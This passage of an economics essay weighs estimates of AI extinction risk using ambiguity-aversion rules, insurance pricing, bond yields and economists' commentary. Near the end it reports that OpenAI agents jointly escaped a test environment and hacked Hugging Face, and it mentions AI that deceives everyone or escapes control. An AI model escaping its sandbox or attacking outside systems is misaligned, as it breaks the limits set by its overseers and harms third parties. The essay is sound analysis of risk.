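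In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026), an economist who writes for a general audience, instead asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He was responding to a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making experts define the event, set a deadline and wait to see who was right, but waiting doesn't help when the event is everyone's death.

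Harford finds more promise in AIRO because it also covers smaller losses that people can observe and learn from. He reports that in AIRO's forecasts, the chance of AI killing about a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure is slightly below the 6% published at launch, perhaps because the forecasts are updated weekly.

He mainly argues that people make predictions for many reasons, such as making conversation, getting attention or building a reputation, and that even an accurate prediction may not help with a decision. He describes a computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered that people would get it from laptops and games consoles instead of mainframes. He doubts that exchanging P(doom) figures is a good way to start discussing how to regulate AI or prevent it from killing people.

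The advice to begin with mechanisms is sound. A P(doom) of 10% could refer to danger from engineered viruses or from AI that escapes control, and those call for different precautions. Growiec and Prettner showed that people with the same P(doom) can have opposite beliefs about what AI will do. But people still have to estimate the size of the risks before they can set a budget.

The figures Harford quotes are also less reassuring than they look. Suppose such a catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening by 2050 and would kill a tenth of Americans. Each American then has a 0.4% chance of dying in it. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk would be worth $40,000 per person, or roughly $1,700 a year until 2050, about 2% of GDP.

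### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will go. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone, so Alexander tries adding three others that might make it follow.

The missing premise might be that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the risk should stay very low until strong evidence raises it. Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The situation would be radically uncertain, but nobody would call it safe just because starships have never killed anyone. The base rate also depends on which past cases are compared with AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity.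 But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one disappeared every time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, and choosing between them requires the kind of argument that Cowen wants to avoid.

Perhaps the premise is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so if there are 100, its chance might seem to be 1%. Alexander answers that this works only if the futures are equally likely and equally specific. By the same reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by inventing more reasons for the aliens' visit.

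Or the premise might be that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when some experts said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had done the studies, so there was no evidence either way.

These replies refute the inference that AI is safe because we don't know what it will do. They don't show that the risk is high, and Alexander's own estimate of 33% rests on other arguments. He also says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule has the same weakness as counting futures. Someone who knew nothing would give 50% each to "AI causes extinction", "AI brings a golden age" and "AI changes little", which adds up to 150%.

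Alexander also does not answer Cowen's claims that standing still is impossible and that China would take the lead. Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* reports that Cowen complained about this. These claims concern the alternatives to AI and would matter however risky AI is. They give good reason to doubt that one country could make the world safe by stopping AI development, but little reason to spend less on safety research. Aschenbrenner wanted to expand that research enormously without halting development.

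Aschenbrenner also questions Cowen's record. A year earlier, Cowen had been just as agnostic about the pace of AI progress and was wrong, while many of the people who had expected rapid progress were now worried about controlling AI. Their successful forecast is modest evidence that they are also right to worry, and it shows that the claim "nobody can predict this" is sometimes false. Aschenbrenner's own estimate of the risk was about 5% over 20 years.

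### Rules for unknown odds

Someone who accepts that the odds are unknown still needs a way to choose. Economists have studied this since at least 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

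Suppose, for example, that welfare is 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. The risk of extinction is either 0.01% or 10%, and the two figures are equally credible. A safety programme would halve the risk, whichever it is, but reduce welfare by 3 units. The programme breaks even at a risk of 6%.

| | Risk is 0.01% | Risk is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 99.99 | 90 | 95.0 |
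| With the programme | 97.0 | 92 | 94.5 |

Expected utility uses the average, so it narrowly rejects the programme. Three other rules accept it.

Maxmin, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put into its modern form in 1989, compares options only by their worst cases. The worst case is 90 without the programme and 92 with it.

Smooth ambiguity aversion considers both cases but gives more weight to the worse one. A common version replaces the average with

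−k × ln(average of e^(−v/k))

where v is welfare in each case. A smaller k means a stronger dislike of unknown odds. With k = 10, the programme scores 94.2 and doing without it scores 93.8. With k = 50, the dislike is too weak to change the decision, and the rule rejects the programme.

In robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from engineering, the planner starts with a single best estimate, here 5%, but allows that it may be wrong. The planner imagines an opponent who can make the probability worse but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the estimate. The formula has the same form, except that v is now the final outcome, survival or extinction. With k = 100, the opponent raises the risk from 5% to 12.5% without the programme and from 2.5% to 6.5% with it. After adding the penalties, the score is 91.8 without the programme and 92.8 with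 it, so the planner accepts the programme.

The rules favour caution here because the programme narrows the gap between the good case and the bad one. They may not do so if the precaution has unknown dangers of its own. Suppose the programme is a strict regulation that might cost 8 units instead of 3 because it delays AI that would have prevented a pandemic. If the higher cost could arise when the risk from AI is 10%, the worst case with the regulation is 87, which is below the 90 without it, so maxmin rejects the regulation. If the higher cost could arise only when the risk from AI is 0.01%, the worst case is still about 92, and maxmin accepts the regulation. Cowen's worries about China and about a world without AI would enter this calculation as possible bad cases for a policy of delay.

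Maxmin is also very sensitive to which probabilities people count as credible, so they can still disagree about what it recommends. If the higher credible estimate were 5% instead of 10%, maxmin would rule out the programme even at a cost of 3. If someone insisted on including certain doom, it would justify a cost of almost half of all welfare.

The choice of rule hardly matters for cheap precautions. If the programme cost 0.1 units, it would be worth adopting under all four rules. LawAI argues for a strategy of this kind, "radical optionality", in which governments vigorously adopt measures that make AI safer without greatly slowing innovation, so that they can still decide well later. The strategy is attractive when both too much and too little regulation could be disastrous, but governments can't use it to decide whether to adopt the expensive measures.

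### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd results when the probability is tiny. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small the chance that the promise is true, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

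Some arguments about extinction multiply a tiny change in probability by a huge number of lives. If 10^16 people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. Nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a trillion, has no effect or raises it by as much, so the calculation could support almost anything. Nordhaus's asteroid example and the infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem illustrate the same problem.

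The Pascalian objection loses most of its force at a risk of around 1%, because people routinely take precautions against much smaller dangers. Shulman and Thornley point out that an American's chance of dying in a car accident within ten years is about 0.1%, which is enough to make wearing a seat belt reasonable. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either. A 1% risk of extinction means 3.4 million expected deaths among Americans alive today, without counting future generations.

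If the true risk were one in 100 million instead of 1%, as the answers to the "1 in X" question might suggest, the expected number of American deaths would be about three. Removing the risk would then be worth about $34 million to the country, and only the interests of future generations could justify a large budget. The Pascalian objection would apply in full. Whether it applies to AI therefore depends on which figure is closer to the true risk, and every survey and forecast in the table above points to 1%.

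The objection still partly applies to individual projects. Even if the total risk is 1%, a $10 million grant may have only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe. A single air-safety inspector also has only a minute chance of preventing a crash, but that is no reason to abolish inspections, because many small contributions add up to a large one. However, air-safety officials can check that inspections reduce crashes, while the evidence that a project reduces AI risk at all is often weak. A high total risk doesn't make that evidence stronger.

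### Pricing disasters as terrorism insurers do

Officials could estimate what particular disasters would cost without agreeing on a single probability of doom. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying a method that the US Treasury uses for terrorism. Insurers set most prices from past losses, but there are hardly any for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* names this lack of data as an obstacle and recommends a federal database of AI incidents.

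Terrorism insurers had a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. A 2002 law requires them to offer cover and the government to pay most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has held a yearly "data call", in which officials write a detailed scenario and insurers estimate how much they, other insurers and the government would each have to pay. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond.

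In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and that the cloud service recovers within a week. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his co-authors want similar exercises for disasters caused by AI, such as a financial collapse or an infrastructure failure. Writing the scenarios would reveal weak points, and repeating the exercise would build expertise. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They concede that AI disasters might be global and set off one another, which would make them much harder to price than a bombing. But they argue that many of the losses would resemble those from disasters insurers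 already study, and that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001 too.

They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less attention to implausible disasters. This is less convincing, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and the insurers estimate only what it would cost. A data call therefore produces the size of a loss but not its probability, and calculating an expected loss requires both.

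If a disaster would cost $240 billion, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 240, or about 0.42 percentage points. Engineers may be able to judge whether a particular safeguard does that, even without knowing the total risk from AI.

The method can't be extended to extinction. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters and charge them according to the risk they create, but notes that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe any more than a company could. Insurers' estimates could make large, survivable disasters much easier to plan for, but anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would still have to rely on judgement.

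## What market prices can reveal about AI catastrophe

Insurers cannot price extinction, but some economists argue that financial markets already do. Their argument has three premises:

1. Market prices combine what investors know, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading.
2. If AI were likely to cause a catastrophe, some investors would realise it and their trades would move prices.
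3. Prices have not moved in that way.

They conclude that the danger is small, or that the people who warn of it don't believe what they say. These are separate claims. People's investments may show whether they believe their own warnings, but the danger could be real even if none of them do.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen asks people who fear AI whether they are "short the market", meaning they hold investments that gain when share prices fall. Many answer that nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. In his October 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he replies that there would probably be signs before a catastrophe. A worried investor could profit from those signs and spend the money relieving suffering in Somalia while there was still time.

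At a debate that autumn, several people insisted to Cowen that catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because advanced AI would deceive everyone. He thinks this answer concedes too much, because if prices won't fall even partly in advance, then neither events nor arguments will persuade additional investors. He asks why anyone should hold a view now if another 20 years of evidence won't persuade anyone else of it.

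In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, from August 2026, Cowen advises people worried about AI to keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far "out of the money". A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a fixed date. When the option is far out of the money, that price is well below today's, so the option is cheap and pays only in a crash. If the worriers turn out to be wrong, they can treat the cost as the price of insurance they didn't need. Few of them buy such options, and Cowen suspects that deep down they expect AI to turn out fairly well.

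### What fear would do to interest rates

To judge whether prices show alarm, we need to know how alarm would change them. The clearest prediction concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. People who save give up consumption now in return for more later. They are willing to save a little more only if the real interest rate, r, is at least

r = ρ + δ + γg

This is the Ramsey rule with δ, the yearly risk of extinction, added. People save less if they expect to be much richer, since they will need the savings less, or if they expect to die before they can use them. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest rates.

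If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. An extinction hazard of 1% a year would raise it to 4%, as would an extra percentage point of growth. Growth of 30% a year with no hazard would raise it to 31%. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either rapid growth or extinction from AI.

Uncertainty, by contrast, lowers the real interest rate, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. If AI raised the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2% to 10% without changing the average, the real rate would fall by about 1.9 percentage points at γ = 2.

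Share prices are harder to interpret. In the simplest model, shares are worth one year's dividends divided by r − g. At γ = 2, with the other figures as before, that is 33 times dividends. If growth rises to 10%, the value falls to 9 times dividends, because the interest rate rises by more than growth. At γ = 1, the two rise equally and the value doesn't change. Investors also have to guess whether the profits from AI will go to companies whose shares they can buy, and whether governments will let those companies keep the profits.

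### How large the signal would be

A 30-year bond's yield depends on the average yearly risk of extinction over its term, so even a frightening total risk adds little to it. The table shows how much a given chance of extinction before a bond matures should add to the bond's annual real yield.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
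| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 33% | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |

Jones's 1% risk over 20 years would add 0.05 percentage points to a 20-year yield, and yields often move by that much in a day. Even if investors accepted Jones's figure, the effect would be too small to see in the bond market. A calm market is therefore good evidence that investors don't expect near-certain catastrophe within a few years, but almost no evidence against the smaller risks reported in most of the surveys and forecasts.

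Roughly the same figures apply to the chance that AI makes everyone enormously rich before the bond matures, because an extra dollar would then be worth almost nothing. Bond yields therefore depend on the combined probability of the two extremes.

### Evidence that rates follow expectations

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested whether real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. They mainly used inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. For a larger group of countries, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. After adjusting for the risk of government default, they compared ten-year real rates with growth forecasts for the same ten years.

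An extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher on the inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 points higher on the broader measure. Chow and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which give an average of about 0.5 points. At that rate, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but even a much smaller effect would be unmistakable. Small changes in expected growth would be harder to detect, because changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

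Chow and colleagues had no comparable test for extinction. The indirect evidence is that people who expect to live longer invest more in the future. Malawians saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues also summarise Cold War evidence on saving and the fear of nuclear war, but it is only correlational and, in their summary, points in both directions.

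In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low real interest rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. It is easier to believe that markets would underestimate extinction than a boom. A trader who foresees a boom can bet that interest rates will rise and collect when they do, but one who foresees extinction profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money, and so has less reason to correct the price.

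### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields have since risen. In a March 2026 podcast interview, Basil Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He thought this showed that markets did not expect 30% growth soon, though he said 5% growth would be hard to detect. By 24 September, the 30-year real yield was about 2.95%, according to an investor's newsletter (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

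Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that a US Treasury auction of ten-year bonds in July produced a real yield of 2.438%, the highest since 2008. Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, reports 2.95% for early December. Kotok gave the same figure for 30-year bonds in September, so Lange may have confused the two. If Lange's figure is right, the ten-year yield rose by about half a percentage point in under five months.

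If AI had caused a one-point rise in the 30-year yield, the arithmetic behind the table implies that investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or explosive growth within 30 years from zero to 26%. But the rise has other possible causes. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, links higher borrowing costs to companies' enormous investments in AI as well as to hopes of higher productivity. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if nobody expects a catastrophe.

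Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used daily bond prices to study why the neutral rate has risen. This is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, and many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up how much it changed in the three days around each important piece of news. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings for none of it. The neutral rate fell around AI news, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points depending on the estimate. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

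### What happens when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how markets react to AI news. The July 2026 version examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

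Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, the probability of such a large movement by chance was about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% for a window of 30. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner or later afterwards. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier, and the 13 that moved it later had no clear effect.

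The saving condition predicts the opposite if a better model makes people expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. At γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or lower the combined yearly probability of extinction and an end to scarcity by 0.098 points.

Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors in late 2022 would have had to put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9% a year or more, or about 58% over 30 years. The alternative, a total fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth, would have wiped out most of the economy's normal growth. Neither seems believable, and Andrews and Farboodi turn to other explanations.

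One explanation for the lower yields is that AI shifts income towards shareholders, while people who mainly hold bonds save more because they expect to become poorer. Another is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig suggest a third, that faster growth would make the US government more likely to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. But Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases.

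Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell after companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose after releases of models anyone could download. The speed of AI progress alone would not explain that difference.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", citing an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. Andrews and Farboodi themselves conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves bonds that have no direct connection to AI. The falls in bond yields do count against the idea that each new model makes investors expect faster growth for everyone. But they can't show that investors think extinction unlikely, because one possible explanation is that investors already saw a risk of extinction and then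 lowered their estimate of it.

### Why worriers buy shares

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, gives the simplest reply to Cowen. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026), he reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend call options on the whole stock market, which pay only if prices rise a great deal. These people believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might lead to extinction, but only the first belief offers an obvious way to make money. Yglesias argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

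The writer Tom Chivers made a similar point in the passage that prompted Cowen's August post. Chivers thinks betting against the market would be a terrible idea because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously. He also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, but in that case the bet would be pointless.

Cowen answers that owning shares proves little, because shares usually earn a normal return even if the owner is wrong about AI. This is fair for an ordinary share portfolio but not for call options, which expire worthless unless prices rise sharply. Someone who buys them is betting that AI will be powerful, though not that it will be dangerous. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their advice is so hard to tell apart from the optimists'.

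Holding puts along with shares, as Cowen recommends, would distinguish the two beliefs, but only for some kinds of catastrophe. If everyone dies without warning, no one can use the payout from a put. A put does pay usefully if fear spreads before the catastrophe, or if AI causes a severe but survivable disaster. Cowen thinks most bad scenarios include such a stage, and he may be right.

Fear of extinction alone might not make the option pay. If investors believed there was a one-off 10% risk of extinction, share prices should fall by about 10%, since there would be a one in ten chance that they would not be alive to receive any later dividends. An option that pays only after a 30% fall would remain worthless unless investors put the risk above 30% or panicked for other reasons.

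This also weakens the argument in Cowen's 2024 post. If investors raised their estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%, share prices should fall by about 9% and 30-year yields should rise by about 0.3 percentage points. News about profits or government debt could easily hide both changes. People who worry about AI catastrophe can therefore expect no crash beforehand and still think their arguments will persuade people.

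Direct bets on extinction have a similar problem. Usually, the proposal is for a sceptic to pay the worrier now and for the worrier to repay the money with interest if humanity survives. But an ordinary loan works the same way, since nobody repays one after extinction. On a loan of $100 for ten years at 3%, the borrower owes $134. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time should be willing to owe up to $149. The difference is only $15 over ten years, or about one percentage point of interest a year, which is less than the premium private borrowers usually pay over the government's rate. People who sincerely fear AI therefore have little reason to make such bets, so their reluctance is weak evidence of bad faith.

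### Disasters that leave survivors

Markets are much better suited to pricing disasters that people survive. Research including Robert Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) uses the fear of such disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Shares lose value in a disaster, when their owners are poorest. Bonds that still pay are especially valuable then, so investors accept a low return on them.

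Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves both consumption and the value of shares. At γ = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. This risk therefore lowers the real interest rate by 3 points, and shares have to return about 2 points a year more than bonds in normal years.

A 1% yearly chance of extinction would instead raise the real interest rate by 1 point. It would not widen the gap between shares and bonds because, as Chow and colleagues point out, extinction makes both worthless to everyone. At γ = 1, the risk of the disaster that halves consumption lowers the real rate by 1 point. If investors feared both disasters, the two effects would cancel, and the rate would be the same as if they feared neither.

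The falls in yields around model releases could therefore mean that investors have become more afraid of a disaster they would survive. But that fear should also make lending to companies look riskier. Around the releases that pointed to faster progress, Andrews and Farboodi found no increase in how much more interest companies pay than the government, and no lasting change in the main US share index.

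During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, shares in companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles in Cuba fell further than others, according to one study that Chow and colleagues cite. Another study concluded from share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. Investors may have been right about the risk, or they may have seen no point in selling shares before a war that might make money useless. Share prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

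## What economists have told the public about AI catastrophe

Economists who write for the public can say directly how dangerous they think AI is, whereas market prices are only indirect evidence of what investors fear. Critics who say these economists neglect the danger could mean that the economists never mention extinction, or that they mention it but don't analyse it as they would other risks.

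To test the complaint, we count a commentator as applying the tools of economics if they state a probability, even a rough or borrowed one; state a loss, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money; and compare the risk with the benefits of AI or the cost of a precaution. The conclusion doesn't matter. An economist who put the risk at one in a billion, valued all American lives at $3,400 trillion and concluded that removing the risk was worth only $3.4 million would pass.

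Most of the commentators sampled here wrote about extinction at least briefly, so we can't use this sample to estimate how many economists ignore it. The sample also leaves out Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, two economists who have argued in public about AI catastrophe for years.

### Commentary that drew on the growth models

Tyler Cowen went some way towards this kind of analysis in a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives. He accepts that the probability of extinction is above zero and mentions a Stanford economist's method, evidently Jones's, for weighing it against the gains from AI. He concedes that after this weighing, "You still end up pretty scared." That fairly summarizes Jones's results at γ = 2, where the planner accepts about a 4% chance of extinction, but not at γ = 1, where the planner accepts a one-in-three chance.

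Cowen argues against starting from a probability of catastrophe. He thinks nobody is going to stop AI, so people should ask how to make it safer. He also complains that pessimists lack a large body of peer-reviewed research, and he notes that market prices give no sign that investors are alarmed. His most important claim is that AI will probably lower existential risk overall, because better science will help against the other dangers to humanity.

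He doesn't quantify that claim and says there is no scientific way to measure it, but arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose the other dangers carry an 8% risk of extinction over a century. If AI adds a 1% risk of its own, it has to remove more than an eighth of the other risk to make humanity safer, and if it adds 10%, it can't make humanity safer even by removing all of the other risk.

James Pethokoukis, a policy writer and not an academic economist, wrote about Growiec and Prettner's paper on P(doom) in March 2025. He lists estimates of the probability, from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with several heads of AI companies at 10% to 25%. He reports how much extinction risk the planner in the paper's model would accept in exchange for growth, and that even a planner less averse to risk would give up more than 90% of consumption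 to avoid extinction. He contrasts the many trillions of dollars that the model would justify spending on safety with the paper's estimate of $50 million in world spending in 2020. He also reports Jones's proposed budgets.

His statement that the acceptable risk is below 1 in 100,000 with realistic risk aversion could mislead. That is roughly the limit when risk aversion is γ = 2, but Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, which gives a limit of 0.28%, about 280 times higher. They also base both limits on an implausibly low subsistence level.

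Pethokoukis rejects the paper's implication that people should probably not build transformative AI. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because a machine is not alive and has no goals. If Andreessen is right, that kind of disaster is less likely, but someone still has to estimate how much less likely. Pethokoukis favours more money for safety research and suggests that a large federal programme might be justified. He remains sceptical of dramatic forecasts. In *Superintelligence soon* (July 2026), he doubted the economics of a scenario called AI 2040, even granting its claims about technology.

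Jones has also explained his work to the public himself. He told Gilson in January 2026 that a 1% probability of catastrophe justifies economically large measures, so people don't need to believe the probability is 90% before they act.

Commentators have mostly repeated Jones's numbers without checking them. In *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, Klement reports that society should spend 5.9% of GDP a year if safety measures can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if it also values its children and grandchildren. Klement then says that nobody will spend close to this much and calls the result a theoretical exercise. A better reason to doubt the figures is that the first would fall to zero and the second to 4.9% if the model counted the sacrifice of consumption in every year. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans also repeats Jones's main figures but disputes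 the danger.

### Signs of concern before September 2026

At least two economists discussed human extinction in public before it became front-page news. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave a lecture organised by the University of Tasmania and the Economic Society of Australia. The Australian Treasury published the text as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), which begins with a section headed "The last externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, and extinction is an extreme case.

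The economics blogger Noah Smith changed his mind that year. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he expected that an AI able to control the physical world would also understand that living peacefully with people was a better long-term strategy than killing them, so he gave priority to other dangers. He published "Here's how we're all going to die" on 28 August 2026, and in December, Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, called the threat of AI-designed diseases the most pressing issue facing humanity. People could use AI to design a pathogen to kill, whereas natural pathogens kill as a side effect of reproducing.

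An interview with Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom, describes Smith's main scenario as much worse than Covid-19. Preventing such a pandemic would justify a large budget even if it did not threaten extinction. If it killed about 3% of Americans, ten times the share that Covid-19 killed, the lives lost would be worth roughly $100 trillion at $10 million each. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would therefore be worth about $100 billion a year.

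### The September 2026 controversy

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Coxon's post had 170 million views.

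Smith points out that neither the resignation nor the belief was new. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 over similar fears, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Smith is unsure why Coxon drew so much more attention, but suggests that recent events had prepared the public. AI had just solved a famous problem in mathematics. OpenAI's agents had also worked together to escape a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes the episode.

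The political reaction was quick. Thompson reports that dozens of politicians around the world called for new safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly round-up on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman soon agreed. In the financial press, *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) discussed which risks Anthropic and OpenAI might have to disclose to investors when they sold shares to the public.

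Coxon and Hubinger provided good evidence of what people inside the companies believed, but did not measure the danger. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, makes this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks that Coxon's three years at the two companies qualified him to describe his colleagues' views, but that some of his claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy that distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

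### Economists who took up the news without weighing the risk

Smith, Dean Baker and Paul Krugman all published on the controversy on 14 September. In *The Big Whine*, Baker (2026) accepts that AI could conceivably cause human extinction. He describes his expertise in AI as very limited, but thinks it much more likely that President Trump will lose his temper with another country and cause extinction by starting a nuclear war.

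Baker considers some disasters likelier than extinction, such as an AI that destroys a bank's records or takes over a city's traffic lights. He expects the resulting lawsuits to bankrupt the company responsible, and suspects that AI executives want the government to protect them from this. He also suggests that the executives' warnings of extinction advertise how powerful their products are. He argues that if they believed these warnings, they would shut their companies down, just as a fertiliser company should stop production if it discovered that its product caused cancer.

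Baker's ranking of AI below nuclear war doesn't show how probable either catastrophe is. The ranking is consistent with a 1% risk from nuclear war and a 0.1% risk from AI. At $10 million a life, removing that AI risk would be worth $10,000 to each American. The ranking is also consistent with an AI risk of one in a billion, and removing that would be worth one cent to each American.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied in October to commentators who think warnings of AI catastrophe are a way to make money. He notes that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. He adds that 72% wanted society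 to prioritize AI safety research more. These answers make it hard to dismiss the fear as marketing, though they don't show that it is correct.

Krugman (2026), in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*, takes the warnings much more seriously than Baker does and welcomes the executives' call for a slowdown. His argument is mainly about politics. He notes that Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and compares this with Trump's dismissal of climate change, which Krugman describes as an existential threat that isn't hypothetical at all. He thinks it is basically impossible to say whether people would be less alarmed now if the government had carried out Biden's order. A cost-benefit analysis of the order would need a similar estimate of how much its precautions would have reduced the danger.

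Smith gives more numbers. Besides the medians from the large survey of AI researchers, he reports that their average estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad was between 15% and 20%. The average is more useful than the median for a cost-benefit analysis. Smith writes in his subtitle that he wants to make both sceptics and China "properly scared", which is a problem of persuasion and diplomacy more than of costs and benefits.

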